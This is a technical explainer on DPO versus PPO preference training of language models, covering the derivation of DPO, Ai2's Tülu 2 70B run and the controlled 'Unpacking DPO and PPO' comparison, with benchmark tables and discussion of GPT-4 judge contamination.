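# Nathan Lambert on Tülu 2 and the comparison of DPO with PPO

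## How DPO and PPO train a model on preferences

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) are two methods for training a language model on preference data, which consists of prompts with two answers each, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. PPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm in which the model produces answers, a second model scores them, and training raises the probability of the answers that scored well. DPO trains directly on the recorded pairs, adjusting the model to reduce the value of a single loss function. Developers call both methods reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), although DPO has no reinforcement learning loop and the feedback often comes from a model.

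Nathan Lambert, a researcher with a PhD from Berkeley, has worked on both methods and argued about them in public. In *Farewell Ai2*, published in his newsletter Interconnects, he writes that he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in May 2022 and formed a team there after his blog post on RLHF went viral. He worked at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute, from October 2023 until mid-2026. In a November 2026 talk, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, he gave his title as executive director of Trillium Labs, a new non-profit. At Ai2 he co-authored two works with Hamish Ivison as first author. Tülu 2 (November 2023) included the first public 70-billion-parameter model trained with DPO, which was the largest in its release. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on the same starting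 models and data.

In early 2023 the recipe to copy was InstructGPT's, which OpenAI had published a year before. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Next, a reward model learns from preference data to give any answer a single score, and PPO then trains the language model to produce answers that score higher. In *Lecture 6* of his course on the subject, Lambert recalls that in May 2023 many groups were still struggling to reproduce this pipeline in the open, and that most supposedly aligned models had gone through only SFT. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which introduced DPO that month, called RLHF complex and often unstable. RLHF meant training several language models and sampling from one of them throughout the run. DPO did not catch on at once. The paper's experiments stopped at 6 billion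 parameters, and Lambert later wrote in the post *Tülu 3* that no clearly influential DPO model appeared until the autumn, when developers found that the method needed a lower learning rate (smaller steps in training).

### The objective

Both methods start from the same goal. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for an answer, $\pi$ for the policy (the language model in training) and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting point, usually the SFT model. With $r(x,y)$ as the reward, the goal is

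$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's answers. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to answers that are unlikely under the reference model. A smaller weight $\beta$ lets the policy move further from the reference model.

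A reward model is accurate only for answers like those it learned from, so without the penalty the policy would move toward answers whose high scores mean little. Rafailov and colleagues add that the penalty preserves variety, since the policy could otherwise collapse onto one high-scoring answer. Text consists of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so a developer cannot simply differentiate the average reward with respect to the model's parameters and follow the slope. PPO and DPO get around this problem in different ways.

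### PPO: score fresh answers

PPO needs a reward first. The usual way to get one from pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns two scores into the probability that one answer beats the other:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two gives 88%. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to both scores changes nothing, a fact on which DPO will depend. The reward model is typically a language model whose output layer gives one number instead of a next word. With $y_c$ for the chosen answer and $y_r$ for the rejected one, training minimises

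$$\mathcal{L}_R = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\big],$$

which is small when the model scores chosen answers well above rejected ones.

In each round of the training loop, the policy answers a batch of prompts and the reward model scores each complete answer. An answer may be several hundred tokens long, so PPO needs a way to divide credit for that single score among them. In the version that Ivison and colleagues describe, the last token receives the score, and every token also receives a small KL penalty, $-\beta\,(\log\pi - \log\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Another network, the value model, uses the answer so far to predict the total reward still to come. A token's advantage is the difference between the reward that actually followed and the value model's prediction. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative one less likely.

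A limit on the size of each step gives the algorithm the "proximal" in its name. PPO multiplies the advantage $A_t$ of token $t$ by a ratio $\nu_t$, the token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it, and minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(\nu_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\nu_t,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big].$$

Ivison and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.2$, so raising a good token's probability by more than 20% in one update doesn't increase the objective any further. (Their paper prints the reference model in the denominator of the ratio, where standard PPO has the sampling policy.) The value model also learns to predict the returns better. The policy then generates responses to the next batch of prompts, and the cycle repeats.

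Much of the difficulty lies in details the equations leave out, such as whether to normalise the rewards, what to do with answers that exceed the length limit, and which weights the value model should start from. Ivison and colleagues compared their code with earlier open implementations on eight such choices, and all the implementations agreed on only one.

### DPO: remove the reward model by algebra

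Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the objective has an exact analytical solution, which can be rearranged to give the reward in terms of the policy. The derivation takes four steps.

**Step 1: solve for the best policy.** The KL term is an average over the policy's answers, so it fits inside the same average as the reward. Give each answer a weight, $w(x,y) = e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. After a change of sign and a division by $\beta$, the task is to minimise

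$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log w(x,y)\big].$$

If the weights formed a probability distribution, this would be the KL divergence between the policy and that distribution, and it would reach its minimum when the two were identical. The weights do not sum to one over all answers. Dividing them by their own sum, the partition function $Z(x)$, repairs that, and adds only a term that the policy cannot affect. Hence the optimal policy is

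$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{w(x,y)}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y w(x,y).$$

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. At $\beta = 0.1$, a reward advantage of 0.1 multiplies the odds of one answer over another by $e$, about 2.7. The formula can't be used to generate text, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer.

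**Step 2: rewrite the reward.** Let $\rho^*(y)$ stand for the log-ratio $\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of an answer $y$. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\rho^*(y) + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The reward for an answer is now the sum of two terms, one that measures how much more likely the answer is under the optimal policy than under the reference model, and another that depends only on the prompt.

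**Step 3: substitute into Bradley–Terry.** The preference probability depends on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain $\beta \log Z(x)$, so the term that nobody could compute cancels:

$$p(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho^*(y_c) - \rho^*(y_r)]\big).$$

**Step 4: train the policy on that probability.** Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$, so that the log-ratio becomes $\rho_\theta = \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, and minimise the negative logarithm over the dataset:

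$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho_\theta(y_c) - \rho_\theta(y_r)]\big)\Big].$$

This is the reward model's loss with the score replaced by a scaled log-ratio, which is why the DPO paper is subtitled "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model". The loss has no separate KL term. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) notes, the constraint enters only through the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, a log-ratio of this form can represent any reward function up to a shift that depends only on the prompt. Such a shift affects neither the preferences nor the best policy.

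However, DPO and RLHF are equivalent only at the optimum, assuming that the Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences. A real network trained on a finite set of preference pairs may learn a different policy with DPO than with PPO.

### A worked example

Lambert shows in the lecture that the loss takes four lines of code, and it is easy to work through a single pair by hand. Let $\beta = 0.1$. Before training, the policy and reference model are identical, so both log-ratios are zero. Suppose that after some training the log-ratio is +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The policy now gives the chosen answer about 7.4 times its old probability ($e^2$) and the rejected answer about a twentieth of its old probability. The gap between the log-ratios is 5, and the scaled margin is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

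| Log-ratio, chosen | Log-ratio, rejected | Scaled margin | Implied preference probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| +2 | −3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| −2 | −7 | 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |

Training continues to update the model on this pair, in proportion to one minus the implied probability. That quantity is now 0.38, down from 0.50 at the start. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting necessary because the model could degenerate without it. With $\beta$ at 0.01, the value Ivison and colleagues settled on for DPO, the same log-ratios give a margin of only 0.05 and a loss of 0.67. The gap between the log-ratios would have to reach 50 to bring the loss down to 0.47.

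In the last row of the table, the chosen answer has fallen to about a seventh of its original probability and the rejected answer to about a thousandth, yet the loss is the same as in the row above. DPO rewards the gap between the two answers, so it can lower the probability of even the chosen one. The lost probability goes to answers outside the pair.

Lambert's lecture includes a DPO run on a small Ai2 model in which the margin between chosen and rejected answers widens while the chosen answers become less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, named this effect likelihood displacement and reproduced it with just one prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but other spellings of "yes" took its place, so the change did little harm. When they trained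 OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that became more likely.

In their explanation, each update moves the model's internal state towards the vector for the chosen token and away from the vector for the rejected one. If the two vectors are alike, most of the movement cancels, and the rest may be towards a third token with a quite different meaning. Something similar happens with longer answers when the model represents the chosen and rejected answers in nearly the same way.

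One-token answers are artificial, but Razin and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with direct preference learning to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate dropped from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the pairs whose two answers were most similar prevented the drop, and worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the probabilities of chosen answers also fall on held-out test data. It links this to how developers build datasets such as UltraFeedback, a synthetic collection of about 61,000 pairs. Several models answer the same prompt and GPT-4 scores the results, so the two answers in a pair can easily resemble each other. It is less clear how much this hurts an ordinary chat model, and Lambert writes in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the exact impact is not well known. Researchers are still altering the loss to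 avoid the problem. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues widen the family of penalties that can replace the KL divergence while keeping the optimization problem tractable.

### What each method needs

DPO needs the policy, the reference model and a fixed set of labelled pairs. The reference model never changes, so a developer can compute its probabilities once, store them and remove the model from memory. Lambert says this halves peak memory use. PPO needs the same two models plus a reward model and a value model. It also has to generate new answers throughout the run, which is slow.

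Because its reward model can score any answer, PPO can train on prompts for which nobody has compared two answers. For example, a developer who wants a model to be better at mathematics can add unlabelled mathematics problems. DPO can learn from a prompt only if it comes with a chosen and a rejected answer.

PPO is an online method, so it learns from answers sampled from the current policy. DPO in its usual form is offline. In *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025) define offline methods as those that train only on answers already in the dataset, with no new samples from the policy. Those answers may come from other models and may differ greatly from what the policy would produce. To reduce this mismatch, Rafailov and colleagues advised fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen answers before DPO when the model that generated the pairs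 is unavailable.

The DPO loss does not require old data, however. A developer can pause training, sample new pairs of answers from the current policy, have a model label them, and continue with the same loss. Lambert's textbook describes several online variants of this kind. A comparison of ordinary DPO with ordinary PPO therefore changes both the loss and the source of the answers.

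## Tülu 2: one large training run with DPO

In October 2023 DPO had one well-known success, on a small model. Zephyr-7B-Beta, a chat model from Lambert's former team at Hugging Face, was built on the 7-billion-parameter base model Mistral 7B. It scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, a benchmark on which GPT-4 marks answers out of ten. Meta's Llama-2-Chat 70B, which had ten times as many parameters and had been trained with reinforcement learning on a large amount of human feedback, scored 6.86. In *Zephyr*, a paper with Lambert as third author, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) acknowledged that they had not examined whether the method would work on a model as large as Llama 2 70B.

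Training settings that suit a small model can fail on a large one, and a failed run at 70 billion parameters is expensive. Ai2 already had a project on the question when Lambert joined, and he helped finish it. In *RLHF progress*, his Interconnects post on the release in November 2023, Lambert recalls that since the summer, people had been asking when a notable large model would use DPO.

### A recipe copied from Zephyr

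In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) took Meta's Llama 2 base models at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and ran SFT on each for two passes through 326,154 examples. The largest source was ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. Another 100,000 or so examples came from FLAN, a set of language tasks, and half of those included written-out reasoning. The rest covered code, scientific papers and general instructions, much of it written by GPT models. The mixture was a third smaller than the one for the first Tülu models. The team also tried QLoRA, which saves memory by training only a small set of added weights, but at 70B it reached only 78.6% on AlpacaEval against 86.6% for full training, so they trained all the weights. They called the resulting models Tülu 2 and the versions further trained with DPO Tülu 2+DPO.

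For the DPO stage, the team used Zephyr's settings and its preference data, UltraFeedback. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) drew four models at random from a pool of 17 for each of its 63,967 prompts, and GPT-4 scored their answers from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. For Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues turned these scores into pairs by marking the answer with the highest average as chosen and one of the other three, picked at random, as rejected. They picked at random instead of taking the worst answer because this gave more variety and a harder task.

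Training ran for three epochs in batches of 32 pairs, or roughly 5,700 updates. The weight β was 0.1, ten times the value later chosen for the 2024 comparison with PPO. The peak learning rate was 5 × 10⁻⁷, a twentieth of the rate for SFT on the same 70B model. Lambert writes in Interconnects that many practitioners would find such a low rate confusing, since their default is 3 × 10⁻⁴, 600 times as high. He suspects that something about UltraFeedback also helps DPO.

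The choice of three epochs goes back to Tunstall and colleagues, whose best model had one epoch of SFT followed by three of DPO. Their model overfit after a single epoch of DPO, ranking the training pairs perfectly, but its scores on chat benchmarks did not suffer. When they gave the model more than one epoch of SFT, however, longer DPO training made it worse. Tülu 2 had two epochs of SFT on different data, with a different base model and different training software, so there was reason to doubt that the settings would carry over.

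### How the 70B run went

Lambert writes that the team's first 70B run converged with settings copied directly from Zephyr, and that a first run had never before succeeded in his machine learning career. In a blog post that shares the paper's title, *Camels in a changing climate*, Ivison (2023) also reports that the recipe worked "straightaway".

The paper gives the duration as about seven days on a 512-core TPUv3, a cluster of Google's AI chips. (Its appendix has 512 chips, which would be twice as many cores, and Lambert's post has the run taking "multiple weeks".)

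On AlpacaEval, GPT-4 decides whether a model's answer to each of 805 prompts beats an answer from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Lambert says the win rate rose by 5 points in the first epoch and another 4 in the second. The third epoch added only a little, and the team kept it "for mostly vibes reasons". A win rate near 90% on 805 prompts has a standard error of about one point, so the gain over the first two epochs is well outside the noise from sampling prompts, but the gain from the third may not be. Lambert doubted whether such small differences, measured by a biased judge, meant that the model was changing in the way the team wanted.

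### What changed after DPO

Ivison and colleagues tested every model before and after the DPO stage. The average in the table covers the seven benchmarks above it except MT-Bench, and uses 100 minus the score for ToxiGen.

| Measure | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval (% wins) | 73.9 → 85.1 | 78.9 → 89.5 | 86.6 → 95.1 |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.30 → 6.27 | 6.70 → 7.00 | 7.49 → 7.89 |
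| MMLU (knowledge) | 50.4 → 50.7 | 55.4 → 55.3 | 67.3 → 67.8 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 34.0 → 34.5 | 46.0 → 49.5 | 73.0 → 71.5 |
| BBH (reasoning) | 48.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 49.4 | 68.4 → 66.0 |
| Codex-Eval (coding) | 36.9 → 40.0 | 49.0 → 48.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 |
| TydiQA (multilingual) | 46.4 → 44.5 | 53.2 → 39.7 | 53.6 → 35.8 |
| ToxiGen (% toxic, lower is better) | 7.0 → 0.5 | 1.7 → 1.1 | 0.5 → 0.2 |
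| Average | 54.7 → 56.3 | 61.5 → 61.6 | 73.8 → 72.1 |
| AlpacaEval answer length | 1,248 → 1,437 | 1,034 → 1,414 | 1,011 → 1,414 |

The paper's headline figure is an average improvement of 13% on AlpacaEval, measured relative to the starting scores, which rose by 15%, 13% and 10%. In percentage points, the gains were 11.2, 10.6 and 8.5, or about 10 on average. The 70B model gained the least, but it also had the least room to improve, so its result does not show that DPO works less well at that size.

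The MT-Bench results are less consistent. The 7B model did not improve. At 70B the score rose by 0.4, and nearly half of that came from the reasoning category, which went from 5.5 to 7.0. That category holds only about 20 answers, and on the much larger BBH reasoning benchmark the same model lost 2.4 points. The mathematics and coding categories of MT-Bench fell at all three sizes. It is hard to argue from these numbers that DPO improved the models' reasoning. At 70B, the scores for knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and coding all moved by 2.4 points or less, and the Tülu 2 paper concludes that DPO leaves most capabilities roughly unchanged.

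TydiQA is the exception. In this test the model answers questions in several languages from a passage that contains the answer. DPO lowered the 70B model's score by 17.8 points, enough to reduce its overall average by 1.7 despite the jump on AlpacaEval. The average of the other six benchmarks rose by about one point. SFT had already lowered the TydiQA score from the Llama 2 base model's 62.6. Ivison and colleagues note that the SFT and preference data are mostly English, and suggest that adding other languages at both stages might fix the problem.

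They did not test that explanation, and longer answers could also account for the losses on TydiQA. The benchmark scores an answer by its word overlap with a reference answer, so a model can lose points just by adding words. Answers on AlpacaEval grew by 15% at 7B, 37% at 13B and 40% at 70B. The TydiQA losses also grew with model size, but three models are too few to show that longer answers caused them.

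The ToxiGen benchmark tests how often a model produces hateful text when prompted to. Tülu 2+DPO 7B produced toxic text 0.5% of the time. Zephyr-Beta, which is not in the table, did so 64% of the time, despite being trained on the same preference data with nearly the same DPO settings. Lambert attributes the difference to Zephyr's SFT data, from which its developers had removed many refusals. The two models also had different base models, which could explain the gap, but either way it did not come from the DPO recipe.

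### GPT-4 as labeller and judge

The largest gains came on the two benchmarks scored by GPT-4, which had also scored the answers in UltraFeedback. DPO therefore trained the models towards the preferences of the model that later judged them. GPT-4 also generated many of the SFT examples. Lambert's post describes the overlap as something like a hard-to-measure form of test contamination. Tunstall and colleagues had acknowledged that GPT-4 tends to favour long answers that may be wrong, and models trained on its own output. Ivison warned in the blog post that this arrangement might inflate scores.

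Longer answers may have caused some of that inflation. At 70B, the average answer became 40% longer after DPO. But length is unlikely to explain all the extra wins, because Tülu 2+DPO 70B still wrote shorter answers than its rivals. Xwin-LM 70B, the only open model ahead of it on AlpacaEval, won 95.8% of comparisons, and its answers were about a quarter longer than Tülu's. Zephyr won 86.3%, with answers nearly twice as long as Tülu's. Lambert writes that the team noticed this relative brevity at once but had no causal explanation strong enough to put in the paper.

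Human votes offer a check that does not depend on GPT-4. On Chatbot Arena, people put their own prompts to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMSYS, which runs the site, gave Tülu 2+DPO 70B a rating of 1105 after 2,922 votes in its *Chatbot Arena* (2023) update, one point below GPT-3.5-turbo-0314. Ivison's post could fairly report a tie with that model and first place among the open models tested, although Yi-34B-Chat was only three points behind, a gap far too small to confirm with about 3,000 votes. Llama-2-Chat 70B, which has the same base model, was rated 1069, so Tülu 2+DPO 70B would be expected to beat it about 55% of the time.

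The votes support the claim that this was a strong chat model, but they also show how far AlpacaEval can mislead. AlpacaEval put Tülu 2+DPO 70B ahead of GPT-4-0613, by 95.1% to 91.2%, while human voters rated that version of GPT-4 at 1153, 48 points higher than Tülu. LMSYS listed only the DPO version and not the SFT model, so nobody can tell how much of the human approval came from DPO and how much from the base model and the SFT data.

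A simpler kind of contamination affected TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. Cui and colleagues had included all of its questions in UltraFeedback. They note that TruthfulQA comes with reference answers, which made it easier for GPT-4 to judge honesty, so the preference labels may also have carried information about the test's answers. Ivison and colleagues found the overlap and left TruthfulQA out of every comparison involving a model trained on UltraFeedback. The Zephyr paper had reported a TruthfulQA score of 57.4 for Zephyr, against 44.9 for Llama-2-Chat 70B. Lambert later wrote that both Zephyr and Tülu 2 were contaminated on this test and had some of the best results on it.

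### One run, and no PPO model beside it

The paper describes Tülu 2+DPO 70B as the first stable demonstration of DPO at this scale. A single successful run is enough to show that DPO can work with 70 billion parameters, and later models support this. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Nemotron 4 340B among those that went on to use DPO or a variant of it, so 70 billion parameters did not remain the record for long.

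One run provides much less evidence about why the recipe worked. The team did not train a second 70B model with a higher learning rate, a different β or other preference data. Lambert may well be right that the low learning rate was necessary, but his view rests on what developers had seen across many smaller models. Zephyr and Tülu 2 share both the rate and the dataset, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the rate. The team also did not repeat the run with a different random seed, so there is no estimate of how much the scores would vary by chance. Lambert acknowledged in the post that they had done only one run and needed time for more experiments.

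Ivison and colleagues also call DPO a promising way to train large models on human feedback without PPO's engineering complexity. But the preference labels came from GPT-4, so the run did not test DPO on human judgements, which can be noisier.

The paper offers even less evidence about PPO. Its tables include Xwin-LM 70B, which Tunstall and colleagues classify as a PPO model. Xwin-LM scored slightly higher than Tülu 2+DPO 70B on AlpacaEval (95.8 against 95.1) and lower on MT-Bench (7.53 against 7.89). Its developers had released few details about their training, so the difference could come from the data, the SFT stage or the algorithm. The before-and-after scores in the table compare DPO only with no preference training. A fair test would give DPO and PPO the same starting model and the same preference pairs, and the paper left comparisons with PPO at scale to future work. Lambert (2024),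 in *Life after DPO*, a lecture at Stanford, credited Tülu 2 with starting the debate between the two methods "for real". By then the Ai2 team was running the comparison, with the 13B Tülu 2 model as its starting point.

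## The controlled comparison: data, algorithm, reward model and prompts

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues started almost every run from the same model, Tülu 2 13B after SFT, and changed one component at a time. They trained it with DPO on different preference datasets, switched from DPO to PPO on the same data, used better reward models for PPO, and finally changed the PPO training prompts.

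They scored the results on 11 benchmarks in six categories:

| Category | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Factuality | MMLU |
| Reasoning | GSM8K, BBH |
| Coding | HumanEval+, MBPP+ |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA |
| Safety | ToxiGen; XSTest, which checks that a model refuses unsafe requests but not safe ones that resemble them |
| Instruction following | AlpacaEval 1 and 2; IFEval, in which a program checks whether an answer obeys instructions such as a minimum length |

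The overall score is the average of the six category averages, so TruthfulQA counts as much as the three instruction-following benchmarks together. The team could use TruthfulQA this time because it trained on a version of UltraFeedback without that benchmark's questions. The suite has no multilingual test, although DPO had reduced Tülu 2's performance most on TydiQA, a multilingual benchmark.

### Preference data

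The team kept DPO as the algorithm and compared 14 datasets, counting two versions of UltraFeedback. The table lists nine. Models trained on the other five scored between 56.9 and 57.2, barely above the SFT model.

| Dataset | Source of preferences | Pairs | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, per-aspect scores | Synthetic | 60,908 | 61.0 |
| UltraFeedback, overall score | Synthetic | 60,908 | 60.3 |
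| Nectar | Synthetic | 180,099 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | Human | 158,530 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | Human | 9,270 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Web | 500,000 | 57.8 |
| *SFT model, no preference training* | | | 56.8 |
| AlpacaFarm, human labels | Human | 9,686 | 56.2 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | Human | 20,465 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | Human | 34,269 | 51.5 |

The best and worst datasets are 9.5 points apart, a much larger gap than the team found between DPO and PPO. Most of the gains were in chat-related abilities. UltraFeedback raised truthfulness by 12.7 points and instruction following by 8.6, while no dataset changed factuality by as much as one point.

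Safety explains the poor results from Chatbot Arena. With the 2024 votes, the safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1, which alone lowers the overall average by 5.6 points. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the site's volunteers tend to prefer more toxic answers. Voters who simply dislike refusals would also lower the XSTest score.

The datasets differ in size, prompts, answers and labels, so we can't tell from the ranking why UltraFeedback came first. Comparing the two versions of UltraFeedback is more informative because they share the same prompts and answers. One version uses GPT-4's overall score to pick the chosen answer, and the other uses the average of its scores for separate qualities. The second version did 0.7 points better. HelpSteer also has scores for separate qualities, and it nearly matched HH-RLHF with one-seventeenth as many pairs.

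The team also tested whether it mattered how strong the models that wrote the answers were. It sorted UltraFeedback's 17 models into three groups by their average score from GPT-4. The top group had GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo, Bard and WizardLM-70B, and the bottom group had models such as Alpaca-7B and Falcon-40B-Instruct. For each group, the team built 10,000 pairs from only that group's answers, with the highest-scoring answer as chosen and a random lower-scoring one as rejected. After DPO, the averages were 57.3 for the strong group, 58.1 for the middle and 57.5 for the weak.

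Ivison and colleagues infer that GPT-4's choice of the preferred answer matters more than the quality of the answers. Their test varied the quality of the answers but kept the labelling rule fixed, so it could show that quality matters little, but not how much the labels matter. A direct test of the labels would keep the same answers and make the labels worse. Training on each of the three subsets also improved on SFT by only 0.5 to 1.3 points, against 4.2 for the full dataset, which left little room for differences between the subsets.

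### DPO against PPO

The main comparison used five datasets, with the larger ones cut to 60,908 pairs. For PPO, the team trained a 13B reward model on the same pairs used for DPO, then trained the policy on the prompts from that dataset. Both methods started from the same model and used the same labels. The team tuned the settings for both in pilot runs on HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback.

The last five columns of the table give PPO's score minus DPO's. Factuality, which is not shown, never differed by more than 0.7.

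| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
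| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
| Mean | 57.7 | 58.4 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

PPO had the higher average on all five datasets, by 0.1 to 1.2 points, with a mean lead of 0.7. Ivison and colleagues call the improvement significant (p < 0.05 in a paired t-test), and a test on the five differences in overall average gives p of about 0.04. But five pairs of single runs is a small sample. The paper also reports two scores, 62.2 and 61.7, for PPO setups on UltraFeedback that it describes as the same, and this 0.5-point difference is nearly as large as the mean lead.

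The paper summarises PPO's advantage as better reasoning, coding and safety. The scores for individual datasets support this only for coding, where PPO beat DPO on all five. The mean safety gain of 2.3 points comes from Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four datasets, PPO was slightly less safe on average. If safety were excluded, PPO's overall score on Chatbot Arena would also be lower than DPO's. Most of the reasoning gain comes from Nectar, and the mean gain over the other four datasets is only 0.3 points. PPO was less truthful than DPO on four of the five datasets. A developer could not have used these means to predict which abilities PPO would improve on a particular dataset.

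PPO's advantage over DPO was most consistent on UltraFeedback, where it led in five categories and tied in safety. UltraFeedback was also the best dataset for both methods, so this comparison matters most in practice. But DPO on UltraFeedback scored higher (61.0) than PPO did on any other dataset.

PPO models had a win rate 3.4 points higher than DPO models on AlpacaEval 2 and tended to do better on AlpacaEval 1 as well. Since the instruction-following category rose by only 0.1, their IFEval scores must have been lower by about three points or more. PPO therefore did better with the GPT-4 judge but worse at following checkable instructions.

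The team noticed that PPO models were far more likely to write out their steps on a mathematics problem, even without examples of how to do so. This is a plausible explanation for why PPO might reason better, but the team ran no experiment to isolate its effect. Lambert (2024), in the slides *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO*, summarized the takeaway as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why".

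### Better reward models

PPO lets a developer improve the reward model separately, which DPO does not. The team tried increasing the reward model's size from 13 billion to 70 billion parameters and expanding its training set from UltraFeedback alone to a mixture of about 260,000 pairs from six datasets.

It tested the reward models directly in two ways before using them in PPO. In best-of-N sampling, here with N = 16, the SFT model generates N answers to each question, and only the one the reward model scores highest is evaluated. All the reward models scored the same answers, so any difference in results came from their scoring. RewardBench, a benchmark that Lambert and colleagues had released at Ai2 a few months earlier, measures how often a reward model gives the better of two answers the higher score.

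| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 average | GSM8K after PPO | AlpacaEval 2 after PPO | Overall average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 53.0 | 26.1 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 58.3 | 51.0 | 25.7 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 58.0 | 26.7 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 60.6 | 51.5 | 31.6 | 61.8 |

When the reward model was trained on UltraFeedback, increasing its size from 13B to 70B raised the best-of-16 gain over the SFT model from 5.8 points to a reported 10.3, though the paper's detailed scores imply a gain nearer 10.0. The model trained with PPO improved only from 62.2 to 62.8. The 13B reward model trained on the data mixture had the best RewardBench score but produced the worst policy.

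GSM8K accounts for about 0.4 of that 0.6-point improvement, and this may be partly due to chance. Every GSM8K score in the paper is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the team tested on a sample of 200 questions. A score near 55% on 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a rise from 53 to 58 is not strong evidence of a real improvement. The runs also differed in more than reward model size. The 70B runs used a KL penalty of 0.0325 instead of 0.05, because the larger reward model worked better with a weaker penalty and the smaller one did not.

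The reward model contained information that the policy did not learn through PPO. When the 70B UltraFeedback reward model chose the best of 16 answers from the SFT model, GSM8K accuracy was 67%. After PPO training with the same reward model, the policy reached 58% with one answer per question.

More training against the reward model did not close the gap. When the team continued its best run for three epochs, AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising, but GSM8K scores peaked after one epoch and IFEval scores after about half of one. Weakening the KL penalty also raised AlpacaEval 2 scores and lowered GSM8K scores. As with Tülu 2, GPT-4 both labelled the data and judged the outputs, which may explain why AlpacaEval 2 scores rose while maths scores fell.

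A later Ai2 study, with Lambert as last author, found much the same pattern with more reward models. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built a harder benchmark in which the reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores correlated strongly with best-of-16 results (0.87). The team then ran PPO with 17 of the reward models, starting from the Tülu 3 8B SFT checkpoint, which averaged 54.1 on their test suite.

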